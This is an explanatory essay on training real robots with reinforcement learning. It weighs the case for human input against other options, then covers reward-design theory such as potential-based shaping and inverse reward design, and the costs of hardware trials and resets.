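# Reinforcement learning on real robots without a reward function: why human input is used and what hardware failures cost

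## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. The method has produced strong players of board games and video games. Robots are harder to train this way because they wear out, they can damage themselves or whatever is next to them, and a kitchen or a warehouse has no built-in way to score their actions. Many roboticists therefore have people judge the robot's attempts, show it the task, or take over before it does damage. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Goecks's 2020 doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, gives the reasons for this in three sentences. The ideas behind them are easiest to see in a single task, such as opening a door.

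### Learning to open a door

Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, trained two robot arms to hook a door handle and pull. Twenty times a second, a computer took in an *observation*, 21 numbers giving the angles and speeds of the arm's seven joints, the position of its hand and the orientation of the door. It then sent out an *action*, a speed for each joint. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a small neural network, and it is the only part of the robot that training changes.

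The *reward function* is a formula that scores each moment. Gu and colleagues wrote theirs as

r = −c₁·d(h, e) + c₂·[dᵢ − d(qₒ, q)] − c₃·u²

The first term penalizes the distance between the hand, at e, and the handle, at h. The second rewards opening the door. Here q is the door's measured orientation, qₒ is its orientation when open, and dᵢ is the difference between the two when the door is shut, so the term is zero when the door is shut and positive when it is open. The last term slightly penalizes large motor commands u. The constants c set the relative weight of each term.

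A policy that chased the best score at every instant would do badly, since pulling on a handle costs effort now and pays only once the door swings. So the learning aims at a total, usually the discounted sum

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Gu and colleagues chose 0.98. At 20 steps a second, a reward five seconds away then counts for about 13 per cent of the same reward now. Somebody has to pick γ by hand, and Kober, Bagnell and Peters, in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, their 2013 survey of the field, warn that a low value makes the policy short-sighted and can even make a robot's control unstable.

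One attempt at the door is an *episode*, which lasted 15 seconds in the simulated version of the task. A *reset* follows each episode: the arm returns to its starting position and the door has to be shut again. During the attempts, the computer adds random noise to the actions, because a robot that only repeats what it already does will never find anything better. This is called *exploration*. At first the arms waved about in free space. Then they occasionally bumped into the handle and sometimes pulled it by accident. For a while the score stayed near zero, with the hook beside the handle and the door still shut. After about 2.5 hours, the shared policy opened the door in 20 trials out of 20, while an arm learning alone needed well over four hours.

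The formula above is a *shaped reward*, which gives credit for partial progress. A *sparse reward* gives credit only when the door is open. Gu and colleagues concede that their tasks would have been much harder with a sparse reward, although sparse rewards are often easier to set up. Kober and colleagues explain that if every attempt gets the same score, the learner can't tell which was better, and a robot may succeed by chance so rarely that it wears out first.

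Someone has to design a shaped reward. *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) describes one for another door-opening arm. It rewards approaching the handle, turning it and moving the door, with a small penalty for every step, a penalty for pressing too hard and a large reward at the end. It uses nine hand-picked numbers, including the target angles. Someone also has to measure the door's movement, and researchers have done this with devices that doors in houses don't have. Gu and colleagues attached an orientation sensor to the back of their door. Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a door with a motor that measured its angle and returned it to its starting position, and their robot hand learned to open it in about 16 hours.

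### The argument in four steps

Goecks's three sentences come apart into four steps.

1. Reinforcement learning works where somebody has designed the reward well and the machine can easily get as many trials as it needs.
2. Real robots have no explicit reward function.
3. Trials on hardware are expensive and can end in catastrophic failure.
4. So people should supply the reward and the knowledge of the task, which reduces the number of risky trials and shapes the robot's behaviour safely.

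Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) use nearly the same wording in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*. For step 1, they cite the 2015 work in which a program learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. The example fits because a video game comes with a score and a computer can restart it at will. Restarting matters because, as Goecks reports, such programs may need tens of millions of interactions. He gives an average of 25 million for a simulated humanoid, which would take two weeks of continuous movement at the pace of the door-opening arms.

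The argument has a small logical gap. Step 1 describes where reinforcement learning works, but the argument depends on it working *only* there. The two arms in the door experiment had a well-designed reward, but they took at most about 360,000 steps between them in 2.5 hours. That was enough practice, though far less than a video game can provide.

The worries behind steps 2 and 3 are older than Goecks's version. Kober and colleagues sorted the difficulties of robot learning into four "curses":

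- **Dimensionality.** The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. A seven-jointed arm that bats a ball on a string has 20 such quantities; with only ten levels for each, that makes 10²⁰ situations.
- **Real-world samples.** Hardware costs money, wears out and needs repair, nobody can speed up a physical task, and most tasks need some human supervision, if only to put a fallen pole back on the robot's hand.
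- **Under-modelling and model uncertainty.** A simulator could replace expensive trials, but small errors in it accumulate until the simulated robot and the real one behave differently.
- **Goal specification.** A good reward function is surprisingly hard to write.

Step 2 comes from the earlier idea of goal specification, and step 3 from that of real-world samples. Kober and colleagues call the reward hard to define, but add that writing one is often far simpler than specifying the behaviour itself. Goecks uses stronger wording, writing that in real-world robotics "explicit reward functions are non-existent".

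Taken literally, that is false, because both door tasks used an explicit reward formula on a physical robot. Goecks and colleagues make a milder claim a few lines earlier in the 2018 paper, that building a suitable reward function can be infeasible "in many cases". A more charitable reading of the absolute version is that a physical environment does not come with a score, as a video game does. That seems right, but on this reading step 2 only means that someone or something has to produce the reward, which is the ordinary situation in reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues define a robot's reward function as the user's statement of what the robot should try to accomplish.

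This is why step 4 does not follow from the other three. Even if the reward is missing and trials are dangerous, a person at the robot's side is only one way to fill the gap. An engineer could write a reward formula in advance, or a *reward model*, a learned predictor that scores behaviour, could replace the hand-written formula. A simulator could also work, since the software already has the angle of every simulated door and a crash damages no hardware. *Learning to Open Doors with an Aerial Manipulator* (2023) trained a flying robot's policy on a simulated door.

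The most serious alternative to human input is to train a policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot, which is called *sim-to-real transfer*. If this always worked, steps 2 and 3 could both be true and nobody would need to stand next to the robot. The four-step argument therefore also assumes that simulators are not good enough, a problem known as the curse of under-modelling. Goecks's three sentences leave this premise out, though he raises model error later, among the open questions he takes from Kober and colleagues. How far the premise holds depends on the task. Kober and colleagues found that transfer often works when the robot settles back into a safe state by itself and often fails when it needs constant balancing. Four-legged walking does not seem to fit this pattern well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a later survey by Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues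 (2024), reports that researchers typically train four-legged walking policies in simulation and run them on the real robot without further training, and that several companies have built reinforcement learning into the control of their commercial quadrupeds.

Goecks also prefers people because they decide what the task is and because they have abilities that learning algorithms still lack. The first reason is hard to dispute, but it doesn't fully support step 4. Someone must say that the door should be open, but it doesn't follow that the same person must score every attempt. In the same passage, Goecks mentions an existing, imperfect controller as another possible source of prior knowledge.

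Recent papers emphasise other reasons for using human input. *OHP-RL* (2026) recommends human guidance because data from real robots are costly and because unsafe exploration can stress the hardware or leave it in an unrecoverable state. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also cites costly data and safety risks, and says the alternatives often require extra modelling, training or deployment work. Both arguments are versions of step 3. OHP-RL uses a sparse reward, so its argument for human help does not depend on the absence of a reward.

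### Three things a person can supply

"Human input" covers largely unrelated kinds of contribution, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

A person can **judge outcomes** by rating an attempt, labelling it a success or a failure, or picking the better of two attempts. This *evaluative feedback* addresses step 2 directly, since it can replace the missing reward or train a *success classifier*, a reward model that only decides whether the task is complete. Goecks points out that it requires little of the person, who need not be able to do the task. Someone who could not steer a many-jointed arm through a tight space can still see whether it got through. However, learning can be slow, a fast robot takes several more actions before the person reacts, and people change their standards as the robot improves.

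People can show a robot how to do the task, usually through a *demonstration*, a recording of a person performing it, often by steering the robot. According to Goecks, demonstrations produce stable behaviour quickly. But they also require the most work, fail if the person cannot do the task, and don't help the robot in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

**Protection from damage.** A person watches the robot and stops it or takes over before it hits something. This addresses the danger in step 3. The aim is *safe exploration*, which means trying new actions while keeping the risk of damage or injury low.

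Goecks sorts human input differently, by how it reaches the machine: demonstrations, interventions and evaluations. An *intervention*, in which a person takes control in the middle of an episode, can fall on both sides of the division above. In the 2018 system, the supervisor held down a joystick trigger to override a drone, and the computer added the supervisor's actions to its training data. The same override therefore prevented a crash and taught a correction, though the tests ran in a simulator and no drone was at risk. If such a system outperforms another, the result alone does not show whether the improvement came from preventing crashes or from the added training data. The different kinds of input can be kept separate even when one person provides them all. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator uses a foot pedal to signal interventions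 and corrections to the reward, and the system treats these as different signals.

Each human contribution also has its own possible substitutes. *RARM* (2026) replaces the running judgement with software that compares camera images against one reference demonstration, so it still needs a person once, to provide that demonstration. Gu and colleagues protected the robot with software limits on speed and joint position and a spherical boundary that the hand could not leave, though they needed further rules once the arm touched things. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned program to decide when to intervene and keeps a human override as an outer layer of safety. People also do unskilled work in these laboratories, mainly resets, such as shutting a door so that the robot can practise opening it again. A reset teaches the robot nothing about opening the door, but the next episode can't start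 without it. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that AI coding agents can write the reset routines for a real robot.

### What could count for or against each step

Successes in games and simulators can show that a good reward and plentiful trials are sufficient, as step 1 says, but not that both are necessary. Testing whether both are necessary requires training robots with a sparse reward or few trials, and each success weakens the argument.

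One working formula on one real robot is enough to disprove the absolute wording of step 2. The milder claim, that rewards are often too hard to write, needs other evidence. Theory can show what a formula can express and when it is prone to *reward gaming*, behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Studies of people who write rewards can show how often they make mistakes. A fair count of how often rewards are too hard to write must also consider the instruments they need, because a reward that needs a motor on the door can't be used for most doors.

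Training logs are the useful records for measuring the hours, resets and broken parts that trials involve. These will differ a lot between machines. The three-fingered hand that Zhu and colleagues built cost under $2,500 and could run for up to 24 hours without intervention or damage, while a drone that loses control falls. Accident reports from robots at work can put a price on damage, but they are weaker evidence about training because the robot may not have been learning at the time.

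Step 4 requires controlled comparisons that keep the robot, the task and the number of trials the same, with one human contribution present or absent. If the robot does better with the contribution, people help. Showing that people are *needed* requires a comparison with the best available substitute. Even a clear result may not generalize, since many papers in the field describe a single real-world trial, as Tang and colleagues note.

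The share of steps that people control is also an imperfect measure of human effort, because it leaves out the time they spend watching the robot. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), people controlled roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the recorded steps early in training and 0 to 3 per cent near the end. *UniIntervene++* counts human-controlled steps in the same way. A supervisor who stands beside a robot for four hours and controls it for two minutes has still spent four hours, which only a study of the supervisors would record.

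## Theory: why a robot's reward is hard to write down

According to the milder version of step 2, a good reward is often too hard to write for a real robot. That claim rests on several unrelated difficulties, and solving one may not help with the others. For instance, a better camera makes it easier to see whether a door is open, but someone must still decide how much wear on the arm is acceptable to open it.

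### Measuring the result

Unlike a simulator, a robot in a corridor has only a camera image of the door, so something has to turn the pixels into an angle before the formula of Gu and colleagues can produce a score. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe this as a perception problem in its own right in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of lessons from their own experiments. They also point out that learning directly from images is attractive partly because nobody has to build a vision system by hand, but if the reward must come from the same images, somebody may have to build one anyway to compute it.

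In most of their case studies, Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem. For one door-opening task, an inertial measurement unit, a small sensor that detects rotation and acceleration, supplied the angles of the door and its handle. For a walking robot, an external motion capture system measured the speed. Grasping needed less equipment, because the gripper's encoders measure how far the fingers have closed, and fully closed fingers are holding nothing. The software combined that reading with a comparison of images taken with and without the grasp.

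Another workaround postpones the reward until after training. The robot handles objects without any score and learns to predict how its actions will change the camera image. A person then supplies a picture of the desired result, or marks an object in the image and the place where it should go, and the software searches for actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to that goal. Robots have used this method to put an apple on a plate and fold a pair of shorts. However, the search can exploit errors in the prediction model or in the reward, which made performance inconsistent. A goal picture probably also contains details that don't matter, such as the lighting.

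Ibarz and colleagues concede that none of these methods necessarily extends to every task.

### Waiting for the first success

A sparse reward is the easiest kind to write, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, call it trivial for simple problems. The drawback is that the robot gets no reward until it first succeeds.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), a simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a sparse reward, the arm learned to lift a brick, and it learned to stack when each episode began with the brick already in the gripper. It learned nothing from a sparse reward for the whole task, because random movements are very unlikely to produce a good grasp and then a stack.

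The team kept the sparse reward by starting episodes at random points along successful runs by a previously trained policy, so that the arm sometimes began close to finishing the task. It then learned the whole task in a million steps, which is less than an hour of practice for 16 simulated arms working in parallel. The reward could stay simple because the starting positions supplied the knowledge of how to stack bricks. On a real robot, that knowledge has to come from a person or from an existing controller that can already do the task.

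### When partial credit misleads

Popov and colleagues also tried shaped rewards. At every step, the arm could receive 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for a finished stack. When only grasping and stacking were rewarded, the arm learned slowly, and only to grasp. Adding a reward for approaching the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the full task only after the team added smooth reward terms that increased as the hand neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second.

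The reward terms for stacking bricks with an arm led to several unexpected behaviors. In one case, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it flipped the brick over because the software calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm also sometimes held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping stopped before the reward for stacking began.

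The last failure is odd because the published values favour stacking by a wide margin. An arm that holds the brick for all 150 steps of an episode earns at most 37.5 points, while one that completes the stack after 50 steps earns about 100 points from the remaining steps alone. But lowering the brick reduces the score at first, so a learner that improves by small changes may never learn to stack. The simulator supplied the exact position of both bricks, so poor perception can't explain any of these failures.

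The robot arm that bats a ball on a string with a racket can have a similar problem. If the reward includes the distance between the ball and the highest point it should reach, many solutions would simply raise the racket with the ball resting on it, as Kober and colleagues explain. They call these solutions locally optimal, meaning that no small change in the movement improves the score, even if proper bouncing would.

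Some reward formulas are worse because the unwanted behaviour earns the most reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust and earns the most by ejecting the dust and collecting it again. More training makes this problem worse, though it might stop the arm from clinging to its brick.

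The same kind of problem can arise when a robot learns to open a door. The reward formula of Gu and colleagues subtracts c₁ times the distance between hand and handle at every step. Suppose an arm with fingers has a bad grip and needs to back off 10 cm for one second to try again. At 20 steps a second, backing off reduces the total reward by 20 × 0.1 × c₁ = 2c₁ (ignoring the discount) before the door has moved. The arm can still learn to let go if the reward for opening the door is large enough, but its first attempts at letting go will all earn less than keeping the bad grip.

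### A shaping rule that keeps the goal

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle where it was riding towards the goal. Brown University (2024) gives a similar example in its course slides, in which a football-playing robot's rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than its reward for scoring.

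A year after the bicycle experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules out this problem. The designer gives every state s of the robot and its surroundings a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the true reward, the bonus

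F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

Klassen (2016), in seminar slides that share the paper's title, gives a simple example. A bicycle has four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Moving one position forwards or backwards loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discount (γ = 1). A naive designer adds 3 points for every forward move between positions. The potential-based version instead assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. The totals below follow from these numbers. A "loop" is one move forward and one move back.

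| Reward | Forward move | Backward move | One loop | Straight to the goal | Ten loops, then the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 | 77 |
| Naive bonus | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 | 116 |
| Potential-based bonus | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 | 86 |

With the naive bonus, every loop adds a point, so after 107 loops the bicycle has outscored the direct route without reaching the goal. If the bonus comes from potentials instead, the bicycle loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out, so a loop lowers the score by 2 points, as it did originally. Every route to the goal scores 9 points more than before, so the ranking of the routes doesn't change.

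Klassen presents the general proof in a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The best action is the one with the highest Q. Adding the bonus changes Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) does not depend on the action, all actions available in that state lose the same amount and the best one remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task.

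Many robot rewards do not have this form. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential-Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that naive reward terms can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants. They explain that the usual direct reward depends on how good the current state is, while a potential-based reward depends on how much the state has improved. The distance term in the door formula is direct. A potential-based version would set Φ to −c₁ times the distance, so the arm would lose points for backing away from the handle and regain them when it returned. Since Φ is zero at the handle, the discounted sum of these bonuses over the detour is exactly zero, however long the arm spends finding a better grip.

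### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The designer still has to choose Φ. Klassen notes that the ideal choice would be the best total reward obtainable from each state, but finding that would already solve most of the problem. In practice, designers estimate it. For a robot crossing a grid in which a move goes the intended way about 80 per cent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell based their estimate on the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. There is no such obvious estimate for a task involving a door or a pile of laundry, and the perception problem would remain because the robot would need to measure whatever quantities Φ depends on.

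A valid Φ can also be useless. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for certain learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as using Φ as the initial Q-values. How much the bonus helps therefore depends on the learner's other initial values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that adding a constant to every potential can make the shaping more or less effective, even though it doesn't change which states the designer prefers. The theorem describes the optimal policy, and a robot that can practice for only a few hours may stop well short of it.

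More importantly, the theorem doesn't help the designer choose the true reward. It preserves the original goal even if that goal is wrong. If the vacuum cleaner's true reward is the amount of dust it collects, no choice of Φ will stop it from emptying its bag onto the floor to collect the dust again.

### Trading results against wear

Even a designer who can measure everything has to decide how much weight to give each part of the goal. Kober and colleagues give the example of a table tennis robot that scores more by hitting the ball very hard but is likely to damage itself or shorten its working life. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) notes that an autonomous car has to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and the law.

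A reward formula expresses such a balance as a set of weights. In the door formula, the constant c₃ sets the penalty for large motor commands. If it is too low, the arm may wear itself out, and if it is too high, the arm barely moves. A sensor can't measure the right value, because it depends on what a repair costs and how soon the door needs to be open. Potential-based shaping doesn't help either, because its bonuses cancel over a round trip, while gearbox wear accumulates in both directions.

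According to Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, reward gaming usually comes from reward formulas that do not account for every trade-off between goals. Designers therefore tend to train a policy, look at what it does and change the reward, repeating these steps until the result is acceptable. This process relies heavily on human judgement between training runs, but no one has to score each attempt.

### Working backwards from demonstrations

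If people can do a task but can't write down its reward, a computer may be able to work out the reward by watching them. This approach, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, searches for a reward that would explain good behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations. Kober and colleagues trace the idea to control theory in the 1960s and economics in the 1970s, and credit Stuart Russell with bringing it to machine learning in 1998. They list successes in outdoor navigation, manipulation and four-legged walking.

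Demonstrations never determine a single reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including whichever one was demonstrated. Excluding the zero reward still leaves many possible rewards, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and by the theorem above, neither does adding a bonus based on any potential.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because two rewards that always lead to the same behaviour are interchangeable. Other ambiguities affect what the robot does in new situations. Someone who opens one door several times may be showing that the door should end up open, or that the hand should go to a point a metre above the floor and move backwards. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, but they lead to different movements at a door with a lower handle. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability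 in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unchanged, so that a designer can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a particular use. It also explains in general terms why combining several sources of data, or demonstrations of several tasks, can narrow the choice.

The method can still be useful despite this ambiguity. Kober and colleagues point to a result by Abbeel and Ng, who considered rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. They required the learned policy to earn the same reward as the demonstrated one, which gives a guarantee about performance even if the recovered reward differs from the expert's. Someone still has to choose the features. Ibarz and colleagues are less optimistic about rewards learned from images, where the lack of a unique answer makes the method hard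 to scale.

### Treating the written reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same backward reasoning to the designer. They argue that writing a reward formula is also human behaviour, and that the formula shows what the designer wanted only in the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her formula leaves out lava because there was none where she tested the robot. A robot that follows the formula exactly may later drive through lava.

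In *inverse reward design*, the robot's software treats the written reward as evidence about an unknown true reward. The central assumption is that designers tend to write formulas that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote, w* for the weights she meant, and M̃ for the training environment. The features φ(ξ) describe a route ξ, for example by how much grass it crosses, and E is the average over the routes the robot would take in training if it followed the written weights. β represents how competent the designer is. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as knowing the true reward only implicitly.

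Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible true reward. If there is no lava in training, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same routes, so the evidence can't distinguish them. The software then samples plausible rewards and chooses a route that does well even under whichever is least favorable to it, which usually means going around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the harder version, although the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no lava detector, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This advantage was harder to obtain when the software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because lava could be classified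 as the target.

The method's obvious drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it didn't expect. The experiments used simple weighted-sum rewards and simulated the designer's mistakes with a mathematical model instead of testing human designers. They are good evidence that the idea is coherent, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a robot in a kitchen.

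He and Dragan's *assisted reward design* collects more information from the designer instead of relying on caution. The software looks for an environment where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. The designer sees the behaviour that the current formula produces there and revises the formula, and the cycle repeats. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen situations faster. The experiments used simulated designers and robotics experts. The method needs a simulator or a learned model that can generate difficult cases, and it works best if those cases cover what the robot will meet after deployment.

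Both methods are based on the concern behind step 2, that people write incomplete rewards. Both still involve a person, who works at a desk rather than beside the robot.

### Where a usable reward exists

Like the door tasks, walking and grasping are exceptions to Goecks's description of rewards as "non-existent". A walking robot can earn reward for staying close to a set speed, and a robot can confirm a grasp from its gripper's encoders and a pair of images.

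In each of these tasks, an instrument can measure success as one or two physical quantities, and people agree on the value they want. Learning also needs little help to start. Speed and door angle change gradually, so a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score. A grasp either succeeds or fails, but it is simple enough that Popov's simulated arm learned it from a sparse reward.

A usable reward can still be incomplete. Ibarz and colleagues found that freely learned gaits may be jerky or waste energy, which can damage the robot. Penalties in the reward can reduce the problem, but the team preferred to build a smooth, periodic leg motion into the policy and let learning adjust it, because this took less tuning. The reward therefore left out much of what they wanted from a good walk.

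Like the sensors on laboratory doors, the instruments limit where such a reward works. The speed reward works only in a room with motion capture equipment. Gripper encoders are on the robot, so the part of the grasping reward that uses them should carry over to new places fairly easily. A reward for tidying a table is harder to write because no single reading corresponds to "tidy", the result depends on where many objects end up, and two people who share the table may disagree about whether the robot has finished.

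## What trial and error costs on a physical robot

According to step 3 of the argument, trials on hardware are expensive and can end in catastrophic failure. The expense depends mainly on how often the robot succeeds by luck and how often it breaks something in the meantime.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a robot moving at random completes its task with probability p in each episode, and each episode lasts t seconds. On average, the robot needs 1/p episodes to succeed once, which takes t/p seconds. With p = 1/10,000 and t = 30, that is 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours of continuous movement. If each episode also has a 1/1,000 chance of damaging the robot, the robot would be damaged about 10 times in those 10,000 episodes. These numbers are illustrative.

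The calculation assumes that p and q stay the same throughout and that no episode affects the next. Even then, the time needed would vary widely by chance. Half of such robots would succeed within 58 hours, but about one in seven would need more than 167. If no episode can bring both success and damage, the chance of reaching the first success with nothing broken is p/(p + q), or about 9 per cent.

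The assumption doesn't hold in real training. With a shaped reward, the robot improves before it has ever succeeded, so p rises. But a worn gear may make the next accident more likely, so q can rise too. The formula also omits resets, and a 30-second reset after each episode would double the 83 hours.

### When a supervisor is worth the wage

The same quantities give a rough rule for deciding whether to pay someone to stand next to the robot. Let H₀ be the robot hours and B₀ the number of breakages without a supervisor, and H₁ and B₁ the same quantities with one. The supervisor earns w per hour, an hour of robot time costs c, and a breakage costs D, which includes parts, labour and the robot time lost during the repair. A supervisor who is present throughout saves money if

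w·H₁ < c·(H₀ − H₁) + D·(B₀ − B₁)

The left side is the wage bill, and the right side is the saving in robot time and repairs. Under the independence assumption, H is t/p (with t in hours) and B is q/p.

The result depends on what the supervisor does. One hypothetical supervisor, a guard, only stops the robot before accidents and prevents nine out of ten of them. Another, a teacher, prevents no accidents directly but shows the robot roughly what to do, which makes success ten times as likely. The table assumes a wage of $30 an hour and robot time at $5 an hour.

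| Supervisor | Robot hours | Breakages | Wages | Total cost at $500 per repair | Total cost at $100 per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 10 | $0 | $5,417 | $1,417 |
| Guard | 83 | 1 | $2,500 | $3,417 | $3,017 |
| Teacher | 8.3 | 1 | $250 | $792 | $392 |

The guard saves money only if a repair costs more than about $278. The teacher would save money even if repairs were free, as long as the teaching shortens training by 75 hours, because $250 in wages would then replace $375 of robot time.

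A guard is better value when one person watches seven robots, because the wage is split seven ways and the break-even repair cost falls to about $40. Guarding also adds almost nothing to the bill if someone has to be there anyway to carry out resets. But the rule compares having a supervisor with having no protection at all, and a sensor that stops the arm on impact might prevent the same accidents for less.

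### Slow practice

Practice is much faster in simulation than on hardware. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand driven by tendons. The policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which a computer cluster produced in about 50 hours. Most of that experience was needed to learn to cope with variations in the simulated physics, but training without those variations still took about three years of simulated experience.

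Teams that train on hardware have to manage with much less experience, and for some tasks they do. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine et al., 2016) describes a room of robot arms that learned to pick up household and office objects from bins. Between 6 and 14 arms worked at a time, and they made about 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. *QT-Opt* (2018), a later system from an overlapping group, used reinforcement learning and seven arms. Its 580,000 grasps took about 800 robot hours, or about five seconds per grasp and 114 hours per arm. The collection was spread over four months and several separate experiments, so the calendar time was far longer than the practice time.

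Grasping is a favourable case because random actions sometimes succeed. Levine and colleagues found that random motor commands picked something up in 10 to 30 per cent of attempts. By the formula above, the first success takes 3 to 10 attempts on average, compared with 10,000 for the illustrative robot. In *QT-Opt*, the robot had more freedom of movement and random actions would rarely have worked, so the team began collecting data with a simple scripted policy that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time. The learned policy took over data collection once its success rate reached 50 per cent.

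A robot that succeeds early may still need much more training to become reliable. When Levine and colleagues trained on roughly the first eighth of their data, the robot failed on 47.5 per cent of its first 30 grasps from a full bin. With half of the data it failed on 25 per cent, and with all of it on 17.5 per cent. The system clearly beat a hand-designed one only once it had trained on about half of the data. *QT-Opt* shows a similar pattern at higher success rates. Its policy succeeded on 87 per cent of grasps after 580,000 attempts, and another 28,000 attempts, with the policy learning as it went, brought it to 96 per cent.

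Real robots have learned to walk with less practice than one might expect. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours without a simulator. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes a two-hour Minitaur run of about 400 episodes and 160,000 steps. That is less than a hundredth of the 25 million interactions that Goecks gives for a simulated humanoid. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, got a four-legged robot walking in 20 minutes, on flat ground, mulch, grass and a hiking trail. They credit recent algorithms and software libraries, together with a carefully tuned controller. The robots and set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison, but the results show that learning on hardware does not always take tens of millions of interactions.

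The choice of algorithm matters for the same reason. Ibarz and colleagues compare two experiments in which real arms learned to stack Lego blocks, one in a little over two hours and the other in about ten minutes. The faster method first learned a simple model of how actions affected the arm and the block. The practice it needs generally grows in proportion to the number of starting positions, so it loses much of its speed advantage when the blocks can be anywhere on the table.

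Training times also leave out failed runs. Someone must choose the learning algorithm's settings, such as how much random noise to add, and Haarnoja and colleagues warn that tuning them on a legged robot may be prohibitively expensive. Ibarz and colleagues add that results can vary widely between runs with the same settings. For a two-hour experiment, trying ten combinations of settings three times each would take 60 hours of walking.

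### The work of resetting

Minitaur, a four-legged robot, had about five metres of floor to walk on. According to Ibarz and colleagues, a person had to carry it back to the start each time it reached the end. It ran 400 episodes in two hours, or one every 18 seconds, so this was hard physical work even if many episodes ended without a reset. In another experiment, someone had to keep putting a hockey puck back where a robot could hit it. In both cases, the experimenters stopped after a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 trials because their backs began to hurt.

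The wish to save time on manual resets also influenced what the robot learned. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* reports that the team's reward penalized Minitaur for pitching too far and for extending its front legs under its body, because these were the most common failures that would require a manual reset.

The grasping experiments avoided most of this work by choosing a task that nearly resets itself. The arm opens its gripper above the bin, the object falls back in, and the arm returns to its starting position. Sloped metal sides kept objects from getting stuck in the corners. In *QT-Opt*, people replaced the objects every four hours during business hours and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends. Ibarz and colleagues report a staffing level of one operator for seven robots.

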